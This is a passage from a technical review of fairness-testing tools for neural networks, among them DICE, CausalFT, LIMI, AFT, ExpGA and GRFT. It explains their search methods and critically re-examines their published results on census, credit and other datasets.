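The usual definition classifies an input as either discriminatory or not, so a search has no measure of progress until it succeeds. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) replaced this definition with a graded measure. Its tool, DICE, keeps the non-protected features fixed, runs the network with all m combinations of protected values, and sorts the resulting probabilities into k groups so that no two in the same group differ by more than a tolerance of 0.025.

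Monjezi and colleagues measure discrimination in bits, as the amount of protected information that the outcome uses. The version based on min-entropy is simply log₂ k. The version based on Shannon entropy also takes account of the sizes of the groups:

Q = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of protected combinations in group i. (This is a simplified form of their equation.) Their example has 16 combinations of sex, race and age.

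| Group sizes | Shannon version | Min-entropy version |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.875 bits | 2.32 bits |
| sixteen groups of 1 | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The two versions rank the middle cases differently. DICE maximizes the number of groups and uses the distance between them only to break ties. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* later targeted the number of distinct outcomes in a search that also uses a constraint solver.

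The earlier worked example, with s = 0.5u − 4 + 0.6p and a sigmoid output, shows the benefit. Only u = 7 and u = 8 are discriminatory, but the two probabilities differ by more than 0.025 for every u from 2 to 13, so twelve of the twenty values give two groups. A search that starts at u = 13 can detect that the protected attribute matters and follow the growing distance between the groups towards the boundary. At u = 14 and above, the sigmoid is so flat that both probabilities fall into one group. The measure therefore gives useful feedback over a wider region than the gradient, but it also goes flat far from the boundary.

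The number of groups does not show whether the labels differ, so it cannot replace checking them. At u = 13 there are two groups, but both labels are positive. Conversely, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 share a group although their labels differ, so a score of zero bits does not completely rule out discrimination.

### How DICE searches

In each round of the global phase, DICE takes two random members of the largest group and computes the gradient of the loss for both. To try to split the group, it moves the non-protected features on which the two gradients agree in sign, a rule close to ADF's. Moving the whole group in the same direction can still spread it out if it moves towards the decision boundary, where the sigmoid turns the same gap in score into a larger gap in probability. A gap of 0.6 in score is a gap of 0.008 in probability between scores of 4.0 and 4.6, but 0.146 between scores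 of 0 and 0.6.

DICE starts a local phase whenever the number of groups or the distance between them grows. It passes the input to L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, which tries to fit as many groups as possible between the lowest and highest probabilities. This objective changes only in whole numbers, so it has almost no slope for L-BFGS to follow. Most of the guidance presumably comes from DICE's own step rule, which changes the features with the smallest gradients.

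### What DICE found

Monjezi and colleagues first ran DICE for an hour on each of ten datasets. On the census data, DICE raised the number of groups from about 14 to about 36, out of a possible 40. Only about six of the 230,593 inputs it generated reached the highest number of groups, so a developer with hundreds of thousands of discriminatory instances could start with those.

They also compared DICE with three other tools on the ordinary task of finding discriminatory instances, allowing 15 minutes per run. The table shows averages over ten runs for the most widely used datasets.

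| Dataset and attribute | Aequitas | ADF | NeuronFair | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 10,400 | 18,200 | 21,600 | 79,000 |
| Census, race | 13,200 | 24,100 | 25,900 | 107,000 |
| Census, age | 8,800 | 21,600 | 21,800 | 112,000 |
| Credit, gender | 8,200 | 14,300 | 12,900 | 62,600 |
| Credit, age | 8,400 | 13,400 | 12,900 | 78,700 |
| Bank, age | 11,000 | 7,900 | 9,200 | 47,400 |

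DICE found the most discriminatory inputs in all 21 combinations of dataset and attribute, with at least 2.3 times as many as any other tool. It took 1.46 seconds on average to find its first, compared with 0.03 for Aequitas. On average, 78.2% of the inputs from its local phase were discriminatory, compared with 33.0% for ADF, 29.6% for NeuronFair and 20.6% for Aequitas. For gender on the census data, the totals and success rates imply that DICE and ADF each generated roughly 100,000 inputs, so DICE's lead came almost entirely from its higher success rate. For age, DICE also generated about three times as many inputs as ADF.

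Monjezi and colleagues credit the graded measure for the high success rate of DICE's local phase, but they did not test it with yes-or-no feedback or random steps. The phase's preference for features with small gradients could also produce a high success rate. Monjezi and colleagues did not measure how varied the instances were, so the second weakness that Zheng and colleagues identified may still apply.

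The same experiment contradicts NeuronFair's original results. NeuronFair found more instances than ADF in seven of the 21 combinations, fewer in twelve and the same number in two. The time limit probably explains much of the change. Most of NeuronFair's original lead came from succeeding from more of its 1,000 seeds, and neither tool is likely to get through them all in 15 minutes.

DICE also tries to locate the cause of the discrimination by forcing individual neurons on or off and measuring how the number of groups changes. This is a more direct test than NeuronFair's activation differences. On the census data, switching off one neuron in the second layer cut the average number of groups from 22.7 to 18.2 but also lowered accuracy from 88% to 85%.

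### A misleading version of the measure

*FairLint-DL* brings DICE's measure into a code editor, but its formula does not compute that measure. The formula averages the predicted probabilities over all the protected values and takes the entropy of the average. If a network gives a person a probability of 0.5 whatever their gender, the protected attribute has no effect, but the formula returns 1 bit, its maximum. It returns more than 0.1 bits, the tool's threshold for discrimination, whenever the average probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

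By this measure, 96.0% of 500 census records and all 200 credit records were discriminatory. The credit network was only 68.5% accurate, so its predictions were probably uncertain for most people. The same experiment also reported the ratio of the lowest to the highest probability across protected values. Only 3.5% of the credit records had a ratio below 0.8, the legal rule of thumb. The 96% and 100% figures are therefore not comparable with the shares of discriminatory instances in other studies.

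### CausalFT: choosing which features to hold still

Du and Chen kept the existing search methods but changed which features those methods vary. Their method, CausalFT, tries to identify the feature that interacts most with the protected attribute (marital status for age in the census data) and vary that feature deliberately.

It first builds a causal graph from the training data with LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers which features influence which others, assuming linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. It then takes the features that the protected attribute directly influences in the graph, estimates the strength of each effect, and chooses the most strongly affected feature as the partner. For race in the law-school data, this was the LSAT admission test, with an estimated effect of 4.75, compared with 2.29 for the next feature. The graph comes from the data alone, so the partner is the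 same for every model trained on that data, even if a model has learned a different interaction.

The search then treats the partner as protected too, so the two members of a pair may differ in both, and the program changes only the other features. Many of the resulting pairs don't meet the real definition of discrimination, because the partner may have caused the difference in labels. CausalFT repairs such a pair by looking for a test record that differs from one member only in the protected attribute and gets a different label. About 24% of pairs needed repair, and about 81% of those repairs succeeded.

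Du and Chen added CausalFT to six existing tools: ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, Symbolic Generation, BREAM and ExpGA, which uses a genetic algorithm. They tested a logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks on eight datasets, with 10,000 distinct inputs per run. CausalFT gave significantly better results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons, or 93%. Only a third of the comparisons used the number of discriminatory instances; the rest used measures of group fairness. The table shows the number of discriminatory instances for a six-layer network on the census data.

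| Tool | Gender, without CausalFT | Gender, with | Race, without CausalFT | Race, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 2,910 | 3,010 | 3,610 | 3,820 |
| EIDIG | 3,330 | 3,160 | 3,820 | 3,960 |
| NeuronFair | 3,510 | 3,650 | 4,130 | 4,290 |
| Symbolic Generation | 2,410 | 2,620 | 2,380 | 2,490 |
| ExpGA | 2,660 | 2,740 | 2,400 | 2,510 |
| BREAM | 2,700 | 2,840 | 2,990 | 3,160 |

The gains here are mostly between 3% and 6%, and EIDIG did worse for gender. Du and Chen's own example shows a larger gain of 14%, with NeuronFair going from 3,020 instances to 3,440 for gender in a Dutch census. Even that is small compared with the differences between tools in the DICE experiment.

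The choice of partner seems to matter. Du and Chen also tested partners chosen by correlation, and those chosen by causal effect did significantly better in 64% of comparisons. For gender in the census data, the partner chosen by correlation was type of employer, and five of the six tools found fewer instances with it than with no partner.

The absolute counts are harder to trust. Du and Chen say they counted only pairs containing at least one record from the test data. The credit test set has 300 records, so at most 300 such pairs can differ only in a two-valued gender feature. They report about 2,440 per run even without CausalFT, so the experiment must have counted pairs differently from the description. The comparison also holds the number of inputs fixed, but not the running time. CausalFT added up to about 270 seconds to a run, so it could find a few percent more pairs per input but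 fewer per second.

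## LIMI and AFT: sampling near an approximate decision boundary

Latent Imitator (LIMI) and AFT each build a surrogate, a simple approximation of the tested model, and use it to choose candidates directly instead of searching step by step. BREAM's shadow model is also a surrogate, but BREAM uses it only for gradients. LIMI's surrogate is a flat boundary in the internal space of a generative model, and AFT's is a decision tree. Neither tool needs the tested model's gradients, so both also work on models that have none, such as random forests.

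### How LIMI fits its boundary

LIMI, which Xiao and colleagues presented in 2023, first learns to produce artificial records that resemble the real data. It does this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks with opposite aims. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the latent vector, into a record. The discriminator D looks at a record and estimates the probability that it is real. Both train on the quantity

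E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real record and E stands for an average. The discriminator tries to raise this quantity by telling real records from artificial ones. The generator tries to lower it by producing records that the discriminator takes for real. LIMI uses CTGAN, a GAN for tables that mix numbers and categories, which took 13 minutes to train on average.

Latent vectors are easier to search than records with arbitrary category codes, because a small change to a latent vector usually gives a similar record. Earlier work on images found that a flat boundary in latent space roughly separates images with some attribute from images without it. Xiao and colleagues assume that a flat boundary also roughly separates records by the label the tested network gives them.

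To find that boundary, the program draws a million latent vectors, decodes them into records and runs the tested network on each. It keeps only the vectors whose records the network labels with a confidence above 0.7, and samples from these until it has 50,000 for each label, repeating some if necessary. It then fits a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin:

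w · z + b = 0.

Like MAFT, LIMI needs the network's output probabilities as well as its labels, because its confidence filter uses them. It also needs many queries, since labeling the first million records takes twenty times BREAM's limit of 50,000 queries.

### From a random vector to three candidates

The signed distance of a latent vector from this boundary is (w · z + b) / ‖w‖. LIMI subtracts that distance along the direction of w, which takes the vector to the nearest point on the boundary:

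z₀ = z − ((w · z + b) / ‖w‖²) · w.

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and z = (3, 4). Then w · z + b = 20 and ‖w‖ = 5, so z is 4 units from the boundary. The formula subtracts 20/25 of w, or (2.4, 3.2), and gives z₀ = (0.6, 0.8). This point is on the boundary, because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 − 5 = 0. LIMI calculates this point directly, whereas the global phase of ADF may take ten rounds of gradients to approach the boundary.

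The real decision boundary is unlikely to be flat in latent space, so LIMI also tries a point on each side of z₀:

z₊ = z₀ + λ · w / ‖w‖ and z₋ = z₀ − λ · w / ‖w‖.

Xiao and colleagues set λ to 0.3, which in the example gives (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56). The generator decodes the three points into records, and the program checks each record against its counterparts until it finds a discriminatory one. Each latent vector therefore yields at most one discriminatory instance. LIMI has no local phase.

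### LIMI's original results

Xiao and colleagues compared LIMI with six other tools on neural networks, using seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. One of the six, ExpGA, finds seeds using local explanations, as Symbolic Generation does, then recombines and mutates them with a genetic algorithm. Each run could last up to an hour. The table shows the published results averaged over the seven combinations.

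| Method | Instances found | Instances per second | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 2,451 | 0.7 | 58% |
| Symbolic Generation | 8,121 | 2.3 | 49% |
| ADF | 7,987 | 2.2 | 69% |
| EIDIG | 8,222 | 2.3 | 69% |
| NeuronFair | 8,301 | 2.3 | 69% |
| ExpGA | 49,981 | 24.4 | 55% |
| LIMI | 149,711 | 50.1 | 81% |

Naturalness here measures how closely the distribution of each feature and the relationship between each pair of features match those in the original data. LIMI's lead of 19.65 percentage points is unsurprising, since a GAN is trained to reproduce these patterns. Xiao and colleagues report that, on average, LIMI found 9.42 times as many instances as the other tools and was 8.71 times as fast. The ratio of instances found ranged from 3 against ExpGA to 61 against Aequitas. Quan and colleagues later recorded much lower totals for LIMI on their own networks.

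The totals and the speeds are largely the same measurement. ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair all ran for the full hour, so their totals are their speeds multiplied by 3,600 seconds. LIMI's speed apparently leaves out the time to train the GAN. Adding 13 minutes of training to a one-hour run would lower its speed by 18%.

LIMI had a smaller lead on random forests. It found 10,780 instances on average, compared with 4,881 for Symbolic Generation and 4,323 for ExpGA, and on the bank data it beat Symbolic Generation by only 6,578 to 6,104. LIMI's average was a fourteenth of its average on neural networks. The forests probably take longer to label each record, which would make the speed of generating candidates matter less.

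Retraining on LIMI's instances reduced the share of random inputs that were discriminatory by 45.67% on average. For race on the census data, the share fell from 7.13% to 2.51%, compared with 6.15% after retraining on NeuronFair's instances. In another experiment, the local phases of other tools found about 1.65 times as many discriminatory instances when they started from LIMI's instances as when they started from those of their own global phases.

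### Whether the fitted boundary helps

These results do not separate the effect of the boundary from the effect of drawing realistic records quickly. Xiao and colleagues came closest to doing so when they replaced the fitted boundary with a random one. On the census data, the fitted boundary gave 56,637 instances on average and the random one 8,418, a ratio of 6.7. (The first figure equals the average for λ = 0, so this comparison evidently leaves out the side points.)

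A fitted boundary is therefore much better than a random one. But a tester could also decode the random latent vectors without moving them, and Xiao and colleagues do not report that control. It would have taken little extra computation, because LIMI had already decoded and labeled a million such vectors to fit its surrogate, and only their counterparts remained to be run.

The random boundary is a poor substitute for this missing control. Among the real census records, 16.3% were discriminatory for race and 26.9% for age. At those rates, fewer than 60,000 realistic records would have contained as many discriminatory instances as the random boundary produced, and LIMI started with a million vectors. The random boundary must have moved many vectors away from regions where discriminatory instances are common, so the ratio of 6.7 probably overstates what the fitted boundary adds.

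The published results allow a rough estimate of what plain sampling would have found. The next table shows how well the surrogate matched the network, how common discriminatory instances were before retraining, and how many LIMI found. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures the match as the chance that the surrogate ranks a random positive sample above a random negative one.

| Dataset and attribute | Surrogate's AUC | Share of random inputs | Share of real records | Found by LIMI |
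|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 86.4% | 7.1% | 16.3% | 132,018 |
| Census, age | 86.4% | 10.7% | 26.9% | 148,221 |
| Credit, gender | 67.8% | 14.1% | 15.5% | 164,569 |
| Credit, age | 67.8% | 42.0% | 42.2% | 261,504 |
| Bank, age | 85.6% | 25.8% | 27.9% | 145,901 |
| Medical spending, gender | 84.1% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 109,701 |

LIMI found the most discriminatory instances on the credit data, where its surrogate was worst but such instances were generally most common. If closeness to the surrogate boundary were the main reason for LIMI's success, a poor surrogate should have hurt its results more.

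The two gender runs in the table ended after about 40 minutes, presumably because LIMI reached its limit of a million test cases. If the GAN's records are discriminatory as often as real ones and few are duplicates, a million of them would contain about 155,000 discriminatory instances on the credit data and 117,000 on the medical data. LIMI found 6% more than that on the credit data and 6% fewer on the medical data. Uniform random sampling would have found about 141,000 and 78,000. Under these assumptions, moving the vectors to the boundary gained almost nothing in these two runs, and LIMI beat the other tools mainly because it could check so many records in the time.

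LIMI found twice as many instances with λ = 0.3 as with λ = 0, but this comparison probably overstates how useful the side points are. With λ = 0 the three candidates are identical, so the larger total came from up to three times as many different records.

A distance of 0.3 is also not clearly the best. In the four cases where LIMI used the whole hour, it found 20% to 38% more discriminatory inputs at 0.3 than it averaged at 0.2 and 0.4. In the three cases where it finished early, there was no peak at 0.3, and the best distance was 0.1 or 0.2. The figures for 0.3 are the same as in the main experiment, so the most likely explanation for the peak is that the computer was running faster during those runs.

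### Images, where the protected attribute needs a boundary too

LIMI can change gender in a photograph by fitting a second flat boundary, which separates latent vectors that give male faces from those that give female ones. If w_p is a vector of length 1 at right angles to that boundary, then

z′ = z − 2(w_p · z + b_p) · w_p

is the mirror image of z on the other side. Xiao and colleagues used this to test a network that detects smiles. In an hour they found about 5,000 discriminatory pairs among 50,000 test cases, and in their examples the network labeled the women as smiling and the men as not smiling.

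The faces visibly change gender, which is an improvement on NeuronFair's small pixel changes, but the reflection may change other features too. If women smile more often than men in the GAN's training photographs, a move from male to female may add a slight smile, and the changed label would then be correct. This problem does not arise with tabular data, where only the protected value changes.

### AFT: a decision tree as the surrogate

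In *Approximation-guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2024) presented AFT, a black-box tool that approximates the tested model with decision trees and generates candidates by sampling the trees' paths. The inputs that satisfy every condition on a path form a box, with a range of permitted values for each feature.

The program can read directly from a tree where it predicts discrimination. It needs two paths with different labels and different protected values, whose boxes overlap in every non-protected feature. For any input in the overlap, switching between the two protected values changes the predicted label. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) set out this geometry in full for models that combine many trees in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*.

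In the worked example, where the network's score is s = 0.5u − 4 + 0.6p, a tree with four paths reproduces every label.

| Path | Conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 0, u at most 8 | negative |
| 2 | p = 0, u at least 9 | positive |
| 3 | p = 1, u at most 6 | negative |
| 4 | p = 1, u at least 7 | positive |

Paths 1 and 4 have different labels and overlap at u = 7 and u = 8, which are the only discriminatory values. Paths 2 and 3 also have different labels but share no value of u. A program that draws from the overlap finds a discriminatory instance every time, while uniform random sampling finds one time in ten. If the network also has the weak feature v, no path has a condition on v, so the overlap includes all ten values of v.

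Zhao, Toda and Kitamura report that AFT was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA and found instances that were 1.16 times as diverse. The published code, toda-lab's *AFT*, tests twelve models: a logistic regression, a random forest, a decision tree and a neural network for each of the census, credit and bank datasets. By default it repeats each one-hour run 30 times, far more than most studies in this area. But only three of the twelve models are neural networks, and three are decision trees, which a surrogate tree could in principle copy exactly. An average over all twelve may therefore overstate how well AFT works on neural networks.

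Boundaries that depend on several features at once are especially hard for a decision tree to approximate. Each condition tests a single feature, so the tree can follow a sloping boundary only in steps, and following it closely takes many conditions. If the steps are larger than the band in which discriminatory instances lie, many of the tree's overlaps will fall outside the band.

When the tested model consists of trees, a tester with access to them does not need an approximation. The 2025 paper presents BoxQTE, which uses a constraint solver to find pairs of boxes with opposite labels in the model's trees. Zhao and colleagues tested it on models of 50 trees, each at most three conditions deep, and found it more efficient at fairness testing than AFT, ExpGA, Themis and Symbolic Generation. At any point in its run, BoxQTE can also give upper and lower limits on the share of discriminatory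 inputs, which neither LIMI nor AFT can do.

### What an accurate surrogate can miss

LIMI and AFT check each candidate on the tested model, so an inaccurate surrogate cannot make them report false discrimination. It can still make them waste trials or miss discriminatory instances, so a tester who finds few instances can't tell whether the model is fair or the surrogate is inaccurate.

High accuracy does little to prevent this. In the worked example, a tree with the single condition "u is at least 8" labels 38 of the 40 inputs correctly. But it never uses p, so it predicts no discrimination. The two inputs it mislabels, u = 7 with p = 1 and u = 8 with p = 0, are both discriminatory.

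The same thing can happen with any surrogate that ignores the protected attribute. It gives both members of every discriminatory pair the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them. If the attribute has two values, the surrogate is wrong on only half of the discriminatory inputs. On ADF's census network, 3.14% of random inputs were discriminatory for gender, so a surrogate could match the network on 98.4% of inputs and still predict no gender discrimination.

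*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues) describes the accuracy of an extracted tree as a key challenge for this approach. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee that the tree's error rate is very likely to be below a chosen limit. For the census network, a limit of 2% would still allow a tree that ignores gender.

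Retraining the surrogate corrects only some of its errors. The code for AFT includes two earlier tree-based tools, VBT and VBT-X, which add failed candidates to the tree's training data and fit the tree again. This corrects the tree where it wrongly predicts discrimination, but not where it wrongly predicts none, because the tools generate no candidates there.

LIMI has a different weakness, because its surrogate treats the protected attribute like any other feature. LIMI fits one boundary to the network's labels, and the projection does not depend on which attribute the tester has chosen. Apart from random variation, it therefore generates the same candidates whether it is testing for discrimination by gender, race or age. On the census data, it found 86,065, 132,018 and 148,221 discriminatory instances respectively, and the differences come from the final check. Unlike DICE, LIMI cannot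 move towards the parts of the boundary where the band is wide.

The AUC is also weak evidence that LIMI's boundary is in the right place. It depends only on how the surrogate ranks the samples, and changing b shifts the whole boundary without changing that ranking. A surrogate with a perfect AUC could therefore move every latent vector the wrong distance, and side points 0.3 units away would correct only a small error. LIMI also fits the boundary without the samples the network is uncertain about, which are the closest to the real decision boundary. When Xiao and colleagues included these samples in the measurement, the AUC for the census network fell from 96.7% to 86.4%. Running the network on the projected records and checking how close their scores are to the threshold would be a more direct test.

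Using several tools reduces the risk of missing a whole region of the input space because one surrogate is inaccurate. *Fairness Invariants* (2026), which explains and mitigates unfair decisions, merges the discriminatory instances from several tools, including LIMI and ExpGA.

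## GRFT: a genetic search for seeds and random search around them

LIMI and AFT use a simpler model to choose their candidates. GRFT (Genetic-Random Fairness Testing), which Quan and colleagues presented at ICSE in 2025, searches the tested network itself but uses no gradients. Its global phase is a genetic algorithm, and its local phase takes random one-unit steps. To find out what each phase contributes, Quan and colleagues also paired GRFT's phases with those of gradient-guided tools. These comparisons included a plain random local search, the control missing from the tabular experiments on ADF, EIDIG and MAFT.

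### More starting instances or more trials around each

Before designing GRFT, Quan and colleagues ran the test described earlier, in which ADF found more discriminatory inputs when it spread 100,000 local trials over more starting instances. EIDIG and NeuronFair also found more this way.

| Starting instances | Trials around each | EIDIG | ADF | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 15,438 | 17,694 | 13,232 |
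| 200 | 500 | 19,332 | 21,623 | 16,223 |
| 400 | 250 | 23,058 | 25,341 | 19,296 |
| 500 | 200 | 24,834 | 27,525 | 20,984 |

Going from 100 starting instances to 500 raised EIDIG's total by 61% and NeuronFair's by 59%, because a neighborhood gradually runs out of new instances. EIDIG found about 50 instances around each starting instance with 200 trials, 97 with 500 and 154 with 1,000. If the starting instances in the four rows were alike, the first 200 trials produced a new instance every four trials, and the last 500 of 1,000 produced one every nine.

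The experiment does not count the computation used in the global phase, which Quan and colleagues call minimal. That is reasonable for ordinary networks. EIDIG turned 434 of 1,000 seeds into starting instances on average, so it needs about 1,150 seeds, and at most 11,500 rounds of changes, to get 500. On networks that Quan and colleagues had retrained on data with flipped protected values, it succeeded from only 59 seeds in 1,000. It would need about 8,500 seeds for these networks, and the failed seeds alone would use about 80,000 rounds, nearly as many as the whole budget for the local phase. Reducing the computation needed to find starting instances is therefore most valuable when the network is already relatively fair.

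### ExpGA, an earlier genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and scores each one with a fitness function. It builds the next population by combining the better candidates and changing them slightly at random. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, had already used a genetic algorithm for the local phase of their tool ExpGA.

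ExpGA chooses its seeds with LIME, the explanation method that Symbolic Generation also uses. For each record, LIME ranks the features by their influence on the prediction, and ExpGA keeps the record if the protected attribute ranks high enough. Fan and colleagues set the threshold so that about a fifth of the records qualify. On the census data, the threshold was seventh place among 13 features, so a protected attribute of only moderate importance is enough. Even a high rank would be weak evidence of discrimination, as it was in the hiring audit described earlier, and ExpGA does not check whether its seeds are discriminatory.

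All the seeds form the first population. An input's fitness is the difference in predicted probability between two versions of it with opposite protected values. In each generation, the program draws inputs with a probability proportional to their fitness and swaps stretches of features between random pairs. It then gives each non-protected value a 5% chance of being replaced with a similar one, and checks every input in the new population.

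Fan and colleagues compared ExpGA with ADF and two other tools on networks with five layers of 128 units, repeating the one-hour runs 30 times.

| Dataset and attribute | ExpGA, instances | ADF, instances | ExpGA, success rate | ADF, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, gender | 141,049 | 24,974 | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Census, age | 29,467 | 21,795 | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| Census, race | 30,171 | 8,097 | 33.4% | 17.1% |
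| Credit, gender | 65,009 | 8,052 | 23.1% | 12.9% |
| Credit, age | 34,048 | 5,957 | 73.4% | 27.5% |
| Bank, age | 27,099 | 11,852 | 57.9% | 43.4% |

ExpGA found about four times as many discriminatory instances as ADF on average. It generated more inputs than ADF in every case, and a larger share of them were discriminatory.

Fan and colleagues also ran a random search from ExpGA's seeds. Its success rate never exceeded 6%, and it took six times as long per instance as the genetic search. ExpGA's seeds need not be discriminatory, so the random search first had to reach the band around the decision boundary. A random local search that starts at a discriminatory instance is already in that band, so these results are weak evidence against it.

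*ChiGA* (2026), a successor to ExpGA, replaces the slow LIME explanations with a single chi-squared test of how strongly each feature is associated with the model's predictions. The genetic search starts from random inputs and uses this ranking to decide which features to change. Around a discriminatory instance, it is more likely to change the most important features, which is the opposite of what ADF does in its local phase.

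### How GRFT searches

GRFT moves the genetic algorithm to the global phase and runs it separately for each seed. The seeds come from four clusters of records, as in ADF. For each one, the program goes through these steps:

1. It makes 100 random variants of the seed by changing non-protected features by up to five units and clipping any value that leaves its range.
2. It computes the fitness of every variant and checks whether it is discriminatory.
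3. If any variants are discriminatory, it passes all of them to the local phase and goes on to the next seed.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the fittest variant and replaces the others. To choose a parent for each replacement, it draws three variants at random from the top tenth of the population and takes the fittest. It chooses a second parent in the same way.
5. It mixes the features of the two parents at random. It may then change three non-protected features of the result by up to five units, and it returns to step 2.

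The program gives up on a seed after ten rounds. The fitness of an input x is

F(x) = Σ |f(x) − f(x_k)|,

where f is the network's output probability and the sum runs over all the counterparts x_k with other protected values. The program needs to run the network on these same inputs for the check, so computing the fitness takes no extra runs.

In the worked example with a sigmoid output, the fitness changes with u as follows.

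| u | Fitness | Discriminatory? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.002 | no |
| 15 | 0.013 | no |
| 12 | 0.050 | no |
| 9 | 0.128 | no |
| 8 | 0.146 | yes |
| 7 | 0.147 | yes |
| 6 | 0.132 | no |

The fitness becomes tiny far from the boundary, for the same reason that the gradient does. This does little harm, because step 4 depends only on which variant is fittest, not on how large its fitness is. The search loses guidance only when rounding makes all the outputs equal.

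An input can have high fitness without being a discriminatory instance. If changing age raises an applicant's score from 0.5 to 4.5, the probability rises by 0.37, but both labels are positive. A change from −0.3 to 0.3 raises the probability by only 0.15 but changes the label. The fitness function therefore draws the search both to the boundary and to places where the protected attribute has a large effect and the band is wide.

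It is unclear how much the genetic operations help GRFT find discriminatory instances. The program checks the first 100 variants before it selects or combines any. If 3.14% of the variants are discriminatory, which is the base rate for gender on ADF's census network, 96% of seeds will have at least one in that first batch. GRFT averaged about five starting instances per seed on the census data, which is what 100 random variants would give at a rate of 5%. On such networks, the global phase may be mostly random sampling around real records. Quan and colleagues did not report testing a version that only drew new random variants, which would have settled the question.

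The local phase is the random local search described earlier, with 1,000 trials for each starting instance. The program goes back after a miss but continues from the new instance after a hit, so it can travel a long way from its starting point. (The published pseudocode sets the trial counter to zero only once, which would end the phase after the first starting instance. The totals show that the program does not do this.)

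### Results on ordinary networks

Quan and colleagues ran GRFT and five other tools on six-layer networks, with the usual limits of 1,000 seeds, ten global rounds and 1,000 local trials. The table shows the average number of discriminatory instances over ten runs.

| Dataset and attributes | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | ExpGA | LIMI | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 229,544 | 244,015 | 288,467 | 26,117 | 3,886 | 496,374 |
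| Census, gender | 50,331 | 57,130 | 22,366 | 2,831 | 30,194 | 222,461 |
| Census, race | 45,150 | 53,986 | 37,366 | 33 | 17,848 | 400,136 |
| Census, age and gender | 313,364 | 339,186 | 313,932 | 28,402 | 19,715 | 857,909 |
| Census, age and race | 295,721 | 324,551 | 304,666 | 29,075 | 14,476 | 285,600 |
| Census, race and gender | 125,078 | 145,463 | 83,996 | 8,978 | 33,334 | 599,456 |
| Bank, age | 236,844 | 257,761 | 198,884 | 9,023 | 16,809 | 138,389 |
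| Credit, age | 197,949 | 229,846 | 217,692 | 19,232 | 0 | 497,263 |
| Credit, gender | 30,052 | 31,285 | 136,119 | 0 | 10,724 | 269,214 |
| Credit, age and gender | 238,376 | 259,813 | 265,393 | 23,787 | 26,944 | 336,819 |
| COMPAS, gender | 170 | 244 | 118 | 272 | 11 | 382 |
| COMPAS, race | 150 | 158 | 81 | 84 | 29 | 261 |
| COMPAS, gender and race | 257 | 369 | 153 | 374 | 41 | 475 |
| LSAC, gender | 77,172 | 30,371 | 20,825 | 14,389 | 774 | 265,654 |
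| LSAC, race | 168,425 | 135,550 | 123,468 | 14,070 | 1,399 | 614,612 |
| LSAC, gender and race | 246,745 | 217,002 | 195,091 | 30,744 | 1,563 | 756,486 |

The differences in running time were much larger. The rates in the next table are the average totals divided by the average times.

| Tool | Average instances | Average time | Instances per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 140,958 | 40,573 s | 3.5 |
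| EIDIG | 145,420 | 11,457 s | 12.7 |
| NeuronFair | 138,038 | 33,528 s | 4.1 |
| ExpGA | 13,827 | 22,035 s | 0.6 |
| LIMI | 11,849 | 1,560 s | 7.6 |
| GRFT | 358,843 | 68 s | 5,246 |

GRFT found two and a half times as many instances as EIDIG and produced them about 400 times as fast, partly because it processed many seeds in one batch, which the gradient-guided tools did not do. GRFT also had almost nine times as many starting instances as EIDIG (3,848 against 434), each with its own 1,000 trials, so its larger total does not mean that its individual trials were more successful.

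Quan and colleagues write that GRFT found the most instances for every dataset and combination of attributes, but their table shows two exceptions. On the bank data, GRFT found 138,389 instances while EIDIG found 257,761, and ADF and NeuronFair also found many more than GRFT. GRFT started from 4,229 instances and found about 33 per starting point, while EIDIG started from 576 and found about 448. The variants of one seed lie close together, so their local searches probably found many of the same inputs.

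The other exception is age and race on the census data, where all three gradient-guided tools did better than GRFT. Any input that is discriminatory for age alone is also discriminatory for age and race together, so adding race cannot reduce the number of instances to find. The gradient-guided tools found more instances when race was added, but GRFT's total fell from 496,374 to 285,600. GRFT's total also fell on the credit data when gender was added to age. Something in the search or the runs must have caused these drops.

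Random local search helped little on COMPAS, where ADF's local phase had also failed. GRFT started with an average of 269 instances, and about 269,000 local trials raised the average total only to 372.

The figures for LIMI and ExpGA are hard to reconcile with earlier measurements. Xiao and colleagues recorded an average of about 150,000 instances for LIMI and 50,000 for ExpGA in runs of up to an hour, and Fan and colleagues' results for ExpGA average 54,000. In Quan and colleagues' experiment, ExpGA found 13,827 in six hours, including only 33 for race on the census data. In an online supplement, *Detailed Experimental Results*, they explain that ExpGA's global phase supplied too few good seeds for its genetic search to work. LIMI found nothing for age on the credit data, which had been its best case in the original study. The networks differ, but gaps this large suggest that one or both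 tools did not work as intended. The comparison with ADF is more trustworthy because ADF's totals were closer to the original ones.

Quan and colleagues left DICE out of the main comparison because it took more than four times as long to find only slightly more instances. On the census data, DICE averaged 4.9 days per attribute, according to another of their supplements, *efficiency of grft*. These results are compatible with DICE's large lead in Monjezi and colleagues' experiment, where every tool had to stop after 15 minutes.

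### Repaired and quantized networks

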